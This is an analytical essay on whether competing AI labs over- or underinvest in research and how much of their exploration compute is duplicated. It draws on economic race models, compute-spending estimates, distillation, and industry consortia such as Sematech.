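AI labs pay for compute in both ways. Anthropic's non-cancellable contracts resemble Loury's upfront payment, while its short-term compute is closer to Lee and Wilde's running cost. A larger problem with these models is that a firm's chance of success depends only on its current effort or initial payment, so past progress doesn't give it a lead. Vickers also analyzed multi-stage races, in which firms compete hardest when they are close together and ease off once one gets ahead. That would help explain why labs only a few months apart spend so heavily.

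### When the loser can copy

Loury's race has a single winner, but AI labs that come second can often copy the leader within months. Doraszelski (2008) modeled both extremes in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*. When two firms race and the loser gets nothing, each puts in almost twice the effort that would maximize their joint profit. If the loser can instead copy the discovery immediately and for free, each puts in 44% less than the joint optimum, because it can wait for the other to do the work.

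Between the extremes, Doraszelski found that firms overinvest if losing the race is worth less to them than still being in it, and underinvest if losing is worth more. This result assumes that society's benefit equals the two firms' combined rewards. If customers gain as well, underinvestment becomes more likely.

Sharing all results would bring the labs closer to free copying, which would remove duplicated work but also much of the reason to pay for research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that labs would slow down if each published its capability findings immediately, since none could get ahead. Gan counts the slowdown as a benefit because the model includes a risk of catastrophe that all labs share, as does the race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Without such a risk, the slowdown could mean too little research.

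### Do rivals try the same thing?

Goldstein and Salib's case for having several companies make large bets is weaker if the companies all bet on the same approach. Suppose two labs want to solve the same problem. Method A has a 50% chance of working and method B, independently, has a 30% chance. If a method works, it works for any lab that tries it. If only one lab succeeds, it wins the prize, and if both succeed, each has an even chance of winning it.

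If both labs use A, each wins 25% of the time. A lab that switched to B would win alone 15% of the time and share success another 15% of the time, so its chance of the prize would be 22.5%. Neither lab therefore switches, and they solve the problem half the time. With one lab on each method, they would solve it 65% of the time. In this example, a lab will not switch to B if B's chance of success is below one in three. If both methods cost the same, society would gain from trying B even if its chance were 5%, because a second attempt at A adds nothing.

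In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) reached the same conclusion in a more general model of two firms. They assumed that the winner takes everything, that society benefits only from the better result, and that unusual projects cost more. A firm that moves away from its rival's approach makes it more likely that one of them will succeed when the other fails. The firm ignores the part of that benefit that goes to its rival, so it stays too close to the rival's approach.

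In the model, competition also makes research too expensive and often too risky. Suppose a rival's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5 on some scale of quality. A firm can choose a safe project with the same range, or a risky one that has the same average but ranges from 3 to 6. If the rival gets a 5, the firm's choice of the risky project lowers the rival's chance of winning from certainty to two-thirds. If the rival gets a 4, that choice raises its chance from zero to one-third. The risky project hurts the rival overall, because the rival loses a third of a prize worth 5 and gains a third of a prize worth only 4.

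Dasgupta and Maskin call their finding about similar projects tentative. They also note that two teams making the same discovery does not prove waste, because a sensible planner would sometimes fund both. In their analysis, choosing similar projects leaves too little variety and the race for the prize leads to too much spending, but they could not say whether the market invests too much overall.

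### Several attempts at once

Even a planner who owned every lab would run some projects in parallel. The economist Richard Nelson showed why in 1961 with an invented example about a fighter aircraft, which *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells and extends. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good, which has a 40% chance, or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The planner completes only one design, choosing a good one if any are available.

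| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building two prototypes is faster than building one, and also cheaper, because a second chance of finding a good design saves more than the $10 million it costs. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is best. Scherer added the last row, in which the planner abandons a poor design and tries another. This strategy is the cheapest, but it takes almost eight months longer than building one prototype and finishing it.

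The example describes a single buyer who stops funding the losing designs, although it is often used to defend competition. Three rival companies that each built a prototype and finished their own aircraft would together spend $270 million on average. The first aircraft would take 46.5 months, the same as in the three-prototype strategy, which costs $90.8 million. The extra $179 million would pay for two more aircraft, which might be worthwhile if customers have different needs or if competition lowers the price.

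In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel work when the desired advance is large, the best design is quite uncertain, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. His argument therefore supports parallel work most strongly in the early stages. In AI, small experiments are the closest equivalent to prototypes. Several teams could test different training methods on small models, and a joint project could use the best one in a single large run. This would save much less if the small experiments were poor guides to how a large model behaves, because teams would then have to test the competing methods at full scale.

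Scherer found that the case for parallel work is stronger when the benefits of success are larger, when each attempt is less likely to succeed, and when simultaneous projects can learn from one another. Secrecy between rivals makes that learning difficult. A single organization can also pay for variety. In the atomic bomb program, for example, the US authorities in 1942 backed five ways of producing material for the bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production.

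### Does the economy do too much research?

Race models usually examine one discovery at a time. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, built a model of the whole economy in which companies' research differs from the social optimum for four reasons:

- Inventors capture only part of the value that users get from a new product.
- Later researchers build on a discovery without paying for it, which Jones and Williams call standing on shoulders.
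- A new product takes profits from an old one, which they call creative destruction and which includes business stealing.
- Firms duplicate one another's work when they increase research at the same time, which they call stepping on toes.

The strength of the last effect depends on the research elasticity, the percentage rise in the pace of discovery from a 1% rise in research input. If the elasticity is 1, doubling research doubles the pace. If it is 0.5, doubling research multiplies the pace by about 1.41, and doubling the pace takes four times as much research. Jones and Williams used measured returns to industrial research to derive a plausible lower bound of about 0.5. An earlier study based on patents found about 0.2, but Jones and Williams thought patent counts were a poor guide.

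To compare the four effects, they calculated how much research spending would change if firms took each one into account and ignored the other three:

| Effect | Direction of the error | Change in research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Value that users keep | Too little research | +140% |
| Standing on shoulders | Too little research | +16% to +36% |
| Creative destruction | Too much research | −24% |
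| Stepping on toes, at an elasticity of 0.5 | Too much research | −50% |

The four changes can't be added together, because each affects the size of the others. In the full model, with an interest rate of 7%, companies spent 6.6% of output on research. The best level was 11.1% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 17.0% at 1. At 0.25 it was 6.5%, almost exactly what companies spent. More generally, overinvestment appeared only when the elasticity was very low and the interest rate was high.

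Short product lives did not reverse the result. In one test, Jones and Williams assumed that only a tenth of new designs added anything to what already existed and that a design lasted 1.3 years on average. Companies still did too little research at a 7% interest rate and an elasticity of 0.5.

Denicolò and Zanchettin (2014), in *What Causes Over-investment in R&D in Endogenous Growth Models?*, go further and argue that business stealing can't cause overinvestment on its own in the standard growth models. In the earlier example, a customer values model A at $120 and model B at $130, and each costs $40 to run. If A's maker responds to B by cutting its price to $40, B's maker can charge only $50. It earns $10, which is the value that B adds, and A's lost profit goes to the customer as a lower price. B's maker would then not spend $50 per customer on development. The wasteful outcome occurs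 only if A's maker does not compete hard on price, so that B's maker can keep charging $100.

In the models that Denicolò and Zanchettin examine, overinvestment must instead come from duplicated research or from monopoly pricing that makes research labor artificially cheap. AI pricing falls between the two versions of the example, because older capabilities quickly get cheaper but many customers still pay a premium for closed models.

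### Which assumptions fit AI?

The assumption of a fixed prize fits AI poorly, because better models increase customers' total spending on AI. Losing labs also earn money, so how much labs spend to compete depends on the difference between winning and losing. If the leading lab earns $60 billion and the other four earn $10 billion each, the industry earns $100 billion, but the labs compete for only the extra $50 billion that the leader earns. The contest formula then gives $40 billion of spending instead of $80 billion.

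The race model can predict either overspending or underspending when its numbers are closer to those of the AI industry. If one of five labs takes the lead every four months, the industry makes three advances a year, so each lab's arrival rate is 0.6. At an interest rate of 10%, the threshold is 1 + 4 × 0.6/0.1 = 25, which means the labs overspend unless an advance is worth at least 25 times as much to society as to the winner.

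A ratio that high is possible because the winner's reward ends when a rival catches up, while users keep the improvement. An improvement worth $1 billion a year indefinitely is worth $10 billion today at a 10% interest rate. A lab that captured the whole benefit for four months would earn about $0.33 billion. The ratio of the improvement's value to the lab's earnings would then be 30, and labs would spend slightly too little. If the lab also took an equal amount from rivals' existing profits, it would earn about $0.67 billion, the ratio would be 15, and labs would spend too much. Nobody has measured how much profit AI labs take from each other precisely enough to say which case is closer to reality.

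Surveys suggest that users keep most of the value. Collis estimated in a slide presentation that generative AI gave US users $97 billion of benefit in 2024 beyond what they paid, while the tools' US revenue was about $7 billion. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, estimates the benefit at $172 billion by March 2026. This estimate is based on surveys in which representative samples of adults said how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average was $124.50 but the median was $11.40, so a minority of users account for most of the total.

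These figures can't go straight into the race formula, because they measure the value of having any chatbot. If one lab had never existed, its users could have used a competitor's chatbot and kept most of that benefit. The formula needs the value the next model adds over the current one, which is probably much smaller. The surveys support paying for AI research as a whole more strongly than they support having five labs each do it.

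Jones and Williams' conclusion is similarly limited because it concerns research across the economy, where companies work on thousands of different problems. A small group of labs with similar goals may duplicate much more of each other's work. Investors in young AI companies also tend to demand returns well above 7%. Both conditions for overinvestment are therefore more plausible in AI than in an average industry, and AI labs could do too much research even if the economy as a whole does too little.

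A low research elasticity would not by itself show that labs should merge. Gan assumes an elasticity of 0.5 for compute, so a lab must quadruple its research compute to double its pace at a given level of capability. That applies even if no other lab repeats any of its research. A lab might face diminishing returns because it tries its most promising ideas first, or because more chips don't help when researchers are scarce. Sharing results would prevent labs from repeating one another's experiments, but a merged lab would still run out of good ideas to test.

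## How much of the labs' research is duplicated?

Labs spend most of their development compute on exploration and keep most of the results secret, so they could be unknowingly repeating much of each other's work. Researchers have estimated how much compute goes to exploration, which gives an upper limit on this kind of waste, but nobody knows how much of that exploration is duplicated.

### The small share for final training runs

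Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on the runs that produced their released models:

| Developer | Spending period | Development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

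MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the cost of training the models that each company released over a year beginning one quarter later, since a lab pays for most of the work before a release. They estimated the FLOP behind each model and converted them into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

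Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak operations per second that it achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% utilization for most training and a price of $1.50–$3 per chip-hour. On the chips they assumed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilization takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Within their ranges, the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

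To see how much this uncertainty matters, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values, applying the same price and utilization to every model in each repetition. If they had drawn separate values for each model, high and low guesses would have partly canceled out and made the total look too certain. The utilization of reinforcement learning is unclear, because they give it as 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would roughly triple the estimated cost of that part of training.

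MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that model's compute at $18 million, about 40% of the company's final training compute for 2025, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2% (interval 6.4–23.5%). That figure is too low because it leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still counts its experiments in the total. If Hailuo used 32.7% of development compute, the same as its share of MiniMax's revenue, the corrected figure would be about 18%. The interval is wide enough to include the estimates for all three companies, so the differences between them may not be real.

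The shares for both Chinese companies may also be too high. The figure for Z.ai's spending counts only compute from outside suppliers, not the cost of hardware the company owns. For MiniMax, Epoch AI lists $142 million of development compute in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the figure Denain and Wu used for a full year that includes those months, so the true total for that year was probably higher.

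The OpenAI estimate comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would fall to 8%.

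GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of OpenAI's spending on final runs. Epoch AI estimated that its training used 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days. A run with 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $350 million, compared with roughly $480 million for all the final runs. Even at the top of every range, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of spending on development compute. It is therefore much more certain that final runs take a minority of the money than that their share is 9.6%.

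OpenAI may have shifted further toward exploration since then. Epoch AI reported projections that the company's spending on development compute would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

### A complete account of one model family

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has published much more detailed figures for Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that developing the models took 8.34 million H100-hours. Final runs took 1.49 million of those hours. The other 6.85 million, or 82.2%, went to experiments, failed runs and other development work.

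| Stage | Total chip-hours | Chip-hours in final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on a large body of text | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training on selected data and longer documents | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 91.8% |
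| All stages | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% |

Pretraining has the lowest development share because its final runs are so large. In mid-training, by contrast, the team tried many data mixtures before two fairly short final runs for the larger model and one for the smaller. In an earlier study of pretraining, some of the same researchers put development at only about half of total compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages, each with its own settings and data to test.

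The team used another 4.87 million chip-hours to generate synthetic training data on a supercomputer with a different kind of chip. Morrison and colleagues leave those hours out of the 82.2% because an hour on one chip is not equivalent to an hour on the other, but the carbon emissions from both can be added together. Running the chips emitted roughly 4,080 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Final runs produced 647 tonnes of that, so about 84% came from development and data generation.

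At $2 an hour, the H100 time would have cost about $17 million, so OpenAI's 2024 development budget was roughly 300 times as large. Both developers spent most of their compute on exploration, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to the largest labs. However, the measured share depends partly on which runs are counted as final. The Olmo team fine-tuned its larger model twice with different settings and merged the results. Morrison and colleagues count both as final runs, but a company that released only one of the two versions would probably call the other an experiment.

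The dollar estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai also overstate the share of computation that goes into exploration. Chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail, and researchers stop to fix mistakes, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. If final runs take 10% of spending and experiments achieve half the utilization of final runs, final runs account for about 18% of the operations. Lower utilization in experiments therefore makes the gap between exploration and final runs smaller when measured in operations, whereas Morrison and colleagues say that counting operations would make it larger.

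### Failed experiments are not necessarily waste

Suppose a lab tests 20 ways of rewarding a model during reinforcement learning, and only one works. The lab could not have known in advance which 19 to skip. Work is duplicated only if a rival runs the same tests, so a high figure for exploration can't show how much research the labs repeat.

Labs probably repeat each other's failed experiments more than their successful ones. If a lab tests 20 methods and releases a better model using the one that worked, rivals can study how the model behaves and guess what the lab did, but they can't see the 19 methods it abandoned. A rival that learned only which method worked could run one test instead of 20. It would save less if its own model had a different size or purpose, because the best method might then be different.

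Some parts of exploration would also be much easier to share than others. Synthetic data is the simplest case, since another developer can train on the same files without generating them again. The best settings for a training run are harder to transfer because they depend on the model and its data. Other labs may learn nothing from a run that crashed because of a bug in one lab's software.

Engineering fixes fall in between. In the Olmo team's reinforcement learning, one group of chips generated answers and another used them to adjust the model. The second group spent about 75% of its time waiting for the first. The team avoided an estimated 54% waste by starting new answers as soon as shorter ones finished, instead of waiting for a whole batch. Another lab could use the same technique but would still have to adapt it to its own system.

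### Copying the leader

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several other labs released their own within months, some using several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its guess for o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times as much. Epoch AI also repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

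These labs all had to work out something OpenAI already knew, so some of their work was duplication. However, they knew the method worked, so they could spend less on approaches that might have led nowhere. Five labs with similar reasoning models have therefore not necessarily paid for the same research five times. But some may have been working on the idea before the announcement. In that case, much of the duplication had already happened, and the quick releases would make copying look cheaper than it was.

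A better-documented case comes from biology. In late 2020, Google's DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics knew the outline of its design but not the exact architecture or training methods. Within seven months, they had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold needed about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2. Both teams published on the same day in July 2021.

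If DeepMind had published its full design at the start, the academics could have skipped part of their work, but they might also have had less reason to develop their own design. Their work was therefore part duplication and part new research, and the published results don't show how much of each.

Smaller labs still need to experiment, even though they can copy the leaders. If MiniMax and Z.ai could learn all they needed that way, final runs should take up most of their development budgets. Denain and Wu expected such companies to spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but with only three companies and such wide intervals, this is weak evidence for or against it.

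The smaller labs' heavy spending on experiments has at least two possible explanations. The labs may be repeating tests that OpenAI or Anthropic has already run, because they can't see the results. Or they may be solving problems of their own, such as how to train a good model with little compute. The companies' accounts don't show which kind of work the money paid for.

Ideas also spread between labs through publications, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Epoch AI cites a study which found that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. This spillover is substantial, but Epoch AI doubts that it could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Larger labs also copy from smaller ones, especially those that publish their models. A lab that learns a method on the day of its rival's release still needs perhaps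 three months for a new training run, while the rival continues to improve.

### What distillation can and can't replace

A lab can also copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. In distillation, it trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to transfer R1's reasoning to smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained about 10,000 tokens, they would total about 130 billion, more than 30 times as many as DeepSeek used.

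Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several times over. For example, if a lab has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes that compute four times as effective, the leader still has 2.5 times as much effective compute. The savings can be much larger for a single skill such as school mathematics. But benchmark results may overstate these savings, because some distilled models do well on the tests their developers aimed for and worse elsewhere.

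How well a distilled copy of R1 performs depends heavily on its size. R1 solved 79.8% of problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the smallest model scored 83.9%, compared with R1's 97.3%.

Distillation can't replace all the research behind a reasoning model. The follower still needs its own reinforcement learning and the systems to run it. The leader can also keep its strongest model private or sell access only to selected customers. Distillation also does little for frontier labs working on an ability that no released model has yet.

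### Complaints from China

Prominent people in China have complained about duplication. In November 2023, Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, called the repeated development of foundation models (general models that companies can adapt for many products) a huge waste of society's resources. Baidu had its own model to sell, so it stood to gain if other companies built on existing models instead of training their own.

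In July 2025, China's president, Xi Jinping, asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was talking about local governments investing in the same industries, which can leave a province with a data center that nobody needs even if no researcher there repeats an experiment.

We can't tell from either remark how much research Chinese labs repeat. The number of models is a poor guide, because a company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model adds to the count without redoing most of the work. Chinese labs also publish many of their best models, which should reduce how much others have to rediscover.

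### How much could sharing save?

A simple calculation shows how the answer depends on the missing number. Suppose that N labs have equal development budgets. Each spends a share e of its budget on exploration, and a fraction d of that exploration is common to all of them. Without sharing, the labs pay for the common work N times. With perfect sharing, they pay for it once, which saves

(1 − 1/N) × e × d

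of the industry's development compute. If the labs also release one joint model instead of N separate ones, they need only one set of final runs and save a further

(1 − 1/N) × (1 − e)

Suppose five labs each use the same amount of development compute, with 88% going to exploration, close to the estimate for Z.ai, and half of that exploration is the same at all five. If one lab did the shared work and gave the others its results, the five labs together would save 0.8 × 0.88 × 0.5, or about 35%, of their development compute. Training one final model instead of five would save another 0.8 × 0.12, or about 10%.

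The assumption that half is common has no evidence behind it, since nobody has measured d. Other values give very different answers:

| Common fraction of exploration (d) | Saved by sharing results | Saved by sharing results and releasing one model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 17% |
| 25% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 35% | 45% |
| 75% | 53% | 62% |

The exploration share affects the saving much less. If d is one half, sharing results would save 31% with MiniMax's estimated exploration share of 77%, and 36% with OpenAI's 90%. A better estimate of final-run costs would therefore barely narrow the range of possible savings.

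The number of labs that repeat each piece of work matters more. In the illustration, all five labs do the common half of the research, and sharing saves 35%. If only two labs did each piece of that half, sharing would save 22%. Differences in the labs' size also lower the maximum saving. Suppose that the five largest labs divide their compute in the same way and that OpenAI has already run every experiment the other four are running. On Epoch AI's estimates of compute in use at the end of 2025, sharing would then cut the five labs' exploration by 72%. Five labs of equal size that all did the same research could cut theirs by 80%.

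The formula leaves out the cost of sharing and assumes that a lab can rely on a rival's result without rerunning any of the experiment. It also assumes that the labs do not spend the savings on new experiments.

None of this would reduce inference, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so a 35% saving on development would cut the company's total by only about 18%. Development made up a larger share of Anthropic's bill that year, so the same saving would cut that bill by about 21%. If the five largest labs all divided their compute as OpenAI did, together they would save about 1.1 million H100e, slightly more than Meta's AI lab was using at the end of 2025.

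An outside auditor could estimate how much research is duplicated by drawing a random sample of experiments from one lab's records and checking whether another lab already had the answers. The auditor would have to ask researchers which experiments they would have skipped if they had seen the other lab's results, because two labs might answer the same question with different experiments, such as tests of different data mixtures. Identical tests might also both be necessary if the labs use different model designs. The labs would have to trust the auditor with their most valuable secrets.

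## What happened in other industries?

Economists have much better data on research in older industries than on AI labs. They have estimated how much companies gain and lose from one another's research and studied several attempts to pool it. In most industries, rival research does much more good than harm. Pooling research has sometimes saved money and sometimes produced more results, mainly when the shared work was far from a finished product.

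### Separating spillovers from business stealing

When a company does more research, its competitors may learn from it or lose customers because of it. A study that only measures the change in competitors' value will capture both effects combined, and they may nearly cancel out. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates the two by measuring how close firms are in technology and, separately, in the products they sell.

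Technological closeness comes from patents. If T is the share of a firm's patents in each technology class, the closeness of firms i and j is

Σ(Tᵢ × Tⱼ) / √(ΣTᵢ² × ΣTⱼ²)

The result is 1 if the two firms divide their patents among classes in the same way and 0 if they have no class in common. A firm with all its patents in chips and one with half in chips and half in displays score 0.71. The economists apply the same formula to each firm's sales by industry to measure closeness in products. For each firm, they then add up all other firms' accumulated research twice, weighted first by closeness in technology and then by closeness in products.

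This works because the two measures often differ. A maker of medical scanners and a maker of game consoles may use similar graphics technology but share no customers, so any effect of one firm's research on the other is probably a spillover. If two firms make competing products by different methods, the effect is mostly business stealing.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, applied the method to 1,985 US firms, with data up to 2015. When technologically close firms had 10% more accumulated research, a firm's market value was about 3% higher. When its product rivals had 10% more, its value was about 0.8% lower. They then calculated the return on additional research:

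private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6%

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

The 2.345 is the median ratio of a firm's sales to its accumulated research. A firm's output rises by 0.015% when its own research rises by 1%, and by 0.231% when research by technologically close firms rises by 1%. The 0.043 represents sales taken from rivals. It is half the measured effect of rivals' research on market value, because Lucking and colleagues assume the other half comes from lower prices.

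On these figures, an extra dollar of accumulated research raises the economy's annual output by about 58 cents. The firm that spends the dollar gains about 14 cents a year, including 10 cents taken from rivals. This business stealing is small compared with the 54 cents that other firms gain by learning from the research. The earlier study, with 705 firms, found a similar social return of 55.0% and a private return of 20.7%. Both results fit Jones and Williams' conclusion that companies as a whole do too little research.

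These returns already account for duplication, because research that only repeats a rival's findings doesn't raise anyone's output. But they don't show that companies organize research well, since an industry that earns 58% on its research could still earn more if its companies stopped repeating each other's experiments.

### Why AI labs may differ from the average

The calculation treats all firms as alike in sales, research and links to other firms. A particular industry would overspend only if business stealing were larger than spillovers. Compared with the average, its spillovers would have to be more than 80% smaller, or its business stealing more than five times as large. Half the spillovers combined with three times the business stealing would also be enough.

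A few labs that sell nearly identical products could be that far from the average. When Bloom and colleagues compared pharmaceuticals, computer hardware and medical devices, they found that business stealing was strongest in pharmaceuticals. Lucking and colleagues suggest this is because of "me-too" drugs, which do much the same thing as drugs already on sale. A new chatbot that mainly takes users from other chatbots is similar to a me-too drug.

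But AI labs also use similar technology, so each could learn a great deal from the others. Labs keep more secret than firms that patent their inventions, but the speed at which rivals catch up shows that some knowledge gets out. Nobody has estimated both effects for AI labs.

Such a study would be difficult to do now because it would rely partly on share prices. Using market values, Lucking and colleagues estimated that spillovers were 48% larger and business stealing 38% smaller in 1995–2004, a period that included the dot-com boom, than in the late 1980s. They attribute the change to investors' enthusiasm for companies that did a lot of research. An estimate based on AI companies' current valuations could be too favorable for the same reason.

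Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since good news about a technology can raise both research spending and share prices. Lucking and colleagues therefore used changes in research tax credits, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to such news. The estimated benefit to a firm's market value from research by technologically close firms then fell by two-thirds, leaving it only slightly larger than the harm from rivals' research. But the estimated effect on productivity did not fall, and the social return depends on productivity.

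### When would partners do more research?

Even if rivals' research is worth its cost, the rivals might do better by working together. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research that lowers a firm's own cost of making each unit by x also lowers its competitor's by βx, where β is the size of the spillover, from 0 to 1.

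Once both have done their research, firm i's output is

qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

where the price is a − bQ for total output Q, and A is the unit cost before any research. The term (2β − 1)xⱼ is the effect of the other firm's research. That research makes the other firm a stronger competitor, but it also lowers firm i's costs. The benefit is larger only if β is above one half.

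Firms ignore this effect on each other when they choose their research levels separately, but take it into account when they choose them together to maximize joint profit. They then agree to do more research than they would separately if β is above one half, because each firm's research helps the other, and less if β is below one half, because it mostly hurts the other.

For example, suppose the price is 110 − Q, each unit costs 50 to make before research, and lowering its own unit cost by x costs a firm x². The model then gives these results:

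| Spillover (β) | Arrangement | Cost reduction from own research | Total cost reduction | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Separate research | 15.8 | 18.9 | 57.4 |
| 0.2 | Joint research decisions | 9.5 | 11.4 | 62.4 |
| 0.8 | Separate research | 10.5 | 18.9 | 57.4 |
| 0.8 | Joint research decisions | 18.8 | 33.8 | 47.5 |
| 0.8 | Full merger | 22.7 | 40.8 | 59.6 |
| 1.0 | Separate research | 8.6 | 17.1 | 58.6 |
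| 1.0 | Joint research decisions | 24.0 | 48.0 | 38.0 |

At a spillover of 0.8, a full merger leads to the most research, but customers pay more than they would if the firms stayed entirely separate. Customers do best when the firms cooperate on research and compete for sales. At a spillover of 0.2, customers are better off if the firms don't cooperate at all.

The last two rows show what happens if the firms share every result. If each firm decides alone how much to spend, it relies on the other's work, and both do less research than they would with small spillovers. If they also agree on how much to spend, they do the most research in the table. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* draws the same distinction from later models, in which effective research is lowest when members of a joint venture choose their own contributions and highest when they commit to funding together.

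In an erratum with the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) list conditions that tend to make spillovers large. General research is harder to keep private than work on a particular product, and standardized products make it easier to use someone else's results. Spillovers also depend on the terms of an agreement, and partners that run a shared laboratory can come close to a spillover of 1.

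The model assumes that each firm's research adds something new, so it leaves out duplication. It is therefore more useful for judging whether sharing speeds progress than whether it saves resources. It also treats all research as one activity, although companies usually do some jointly and some alone. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* extends such models to include both kinds. In the extended model, sharing information leads firms to do more of each.

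### Sematech

American chip makers were losing market share to Japan in the 1980s. In 1987, a group of them formed the research consortium Sematech, which soon had 14 members, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments. Its budget was about $200 million a year, nearly half of it from the Department of Defense. Members shared research on manufacturing. For example, Sematech bought and tested new chip-making machines so that each member did not have to run the same tests. The consortium did not design chips and could not sell them. Its members still competed on products and ran their own research programs.

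More than half of Sematech's 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies for 6 to 30 months. Several executives told government auditors that knowledge spread most easily through people who worked together.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of what Sematech did for its members. If Sematech committed members to research that competitors would otherwise have copied for free, members' total research spending should have risen. If it removed duplication, members should have spent less and learned just as much. Irwin and Klenow compared 71 firms, including six members, from 1970 to 1993, and adjusted for age, earlier research spending and other lasting differences between firms.

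As a share of sales, members' research spending, including their Sematech dues, was 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points lower than the comparison predicted. Irwin and Klenow used a middle value of 1.4 points to estimate a saving of about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending. Taxpayers contributed up to $100 million a year, so the saving to the country was closer to $200 million.

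Sematech members' average research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterward, while other firms' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. The saving is therefore an estimate of how much more members would have spent without Sematech, not an actual cut in their spending.

It is harder to tell whether members got the same results for less. Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on investment or productivity, but productivity varied so much from year to year that they could easily have missed one. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percentage points of sales relative to other firms. That is several times the estimated research saving, so most of the increase probably had another cause. A weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and growing demand for microprocessors all helped American chip makers at about the same time.

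Flamm and Wang reexamined the study and found serious problems. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for research spending relative to sales and relative to assets. One published estimate of −1.04 points should have been −0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms did not work directly in chip production. Flamm and Wang corrected the sample and extended it to 1998, but their own estimates were still very uncertain. They concluded that Sematech seemed to reduce members' research spending somewhat.

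They also argue that removing duplication can increase total spending. Suppose two companies each plan a $50 million project that would bring in $90 million, but both first need the same $60 million of preliminary research. Neither would start alone, because it would cost $110 million. If they split the research, each pays $80 million in total and both go ahead. Together they spend $160 million instead of nothing, and they repeat no work. Sharing can therefore work even when it doesn't reduce spending.

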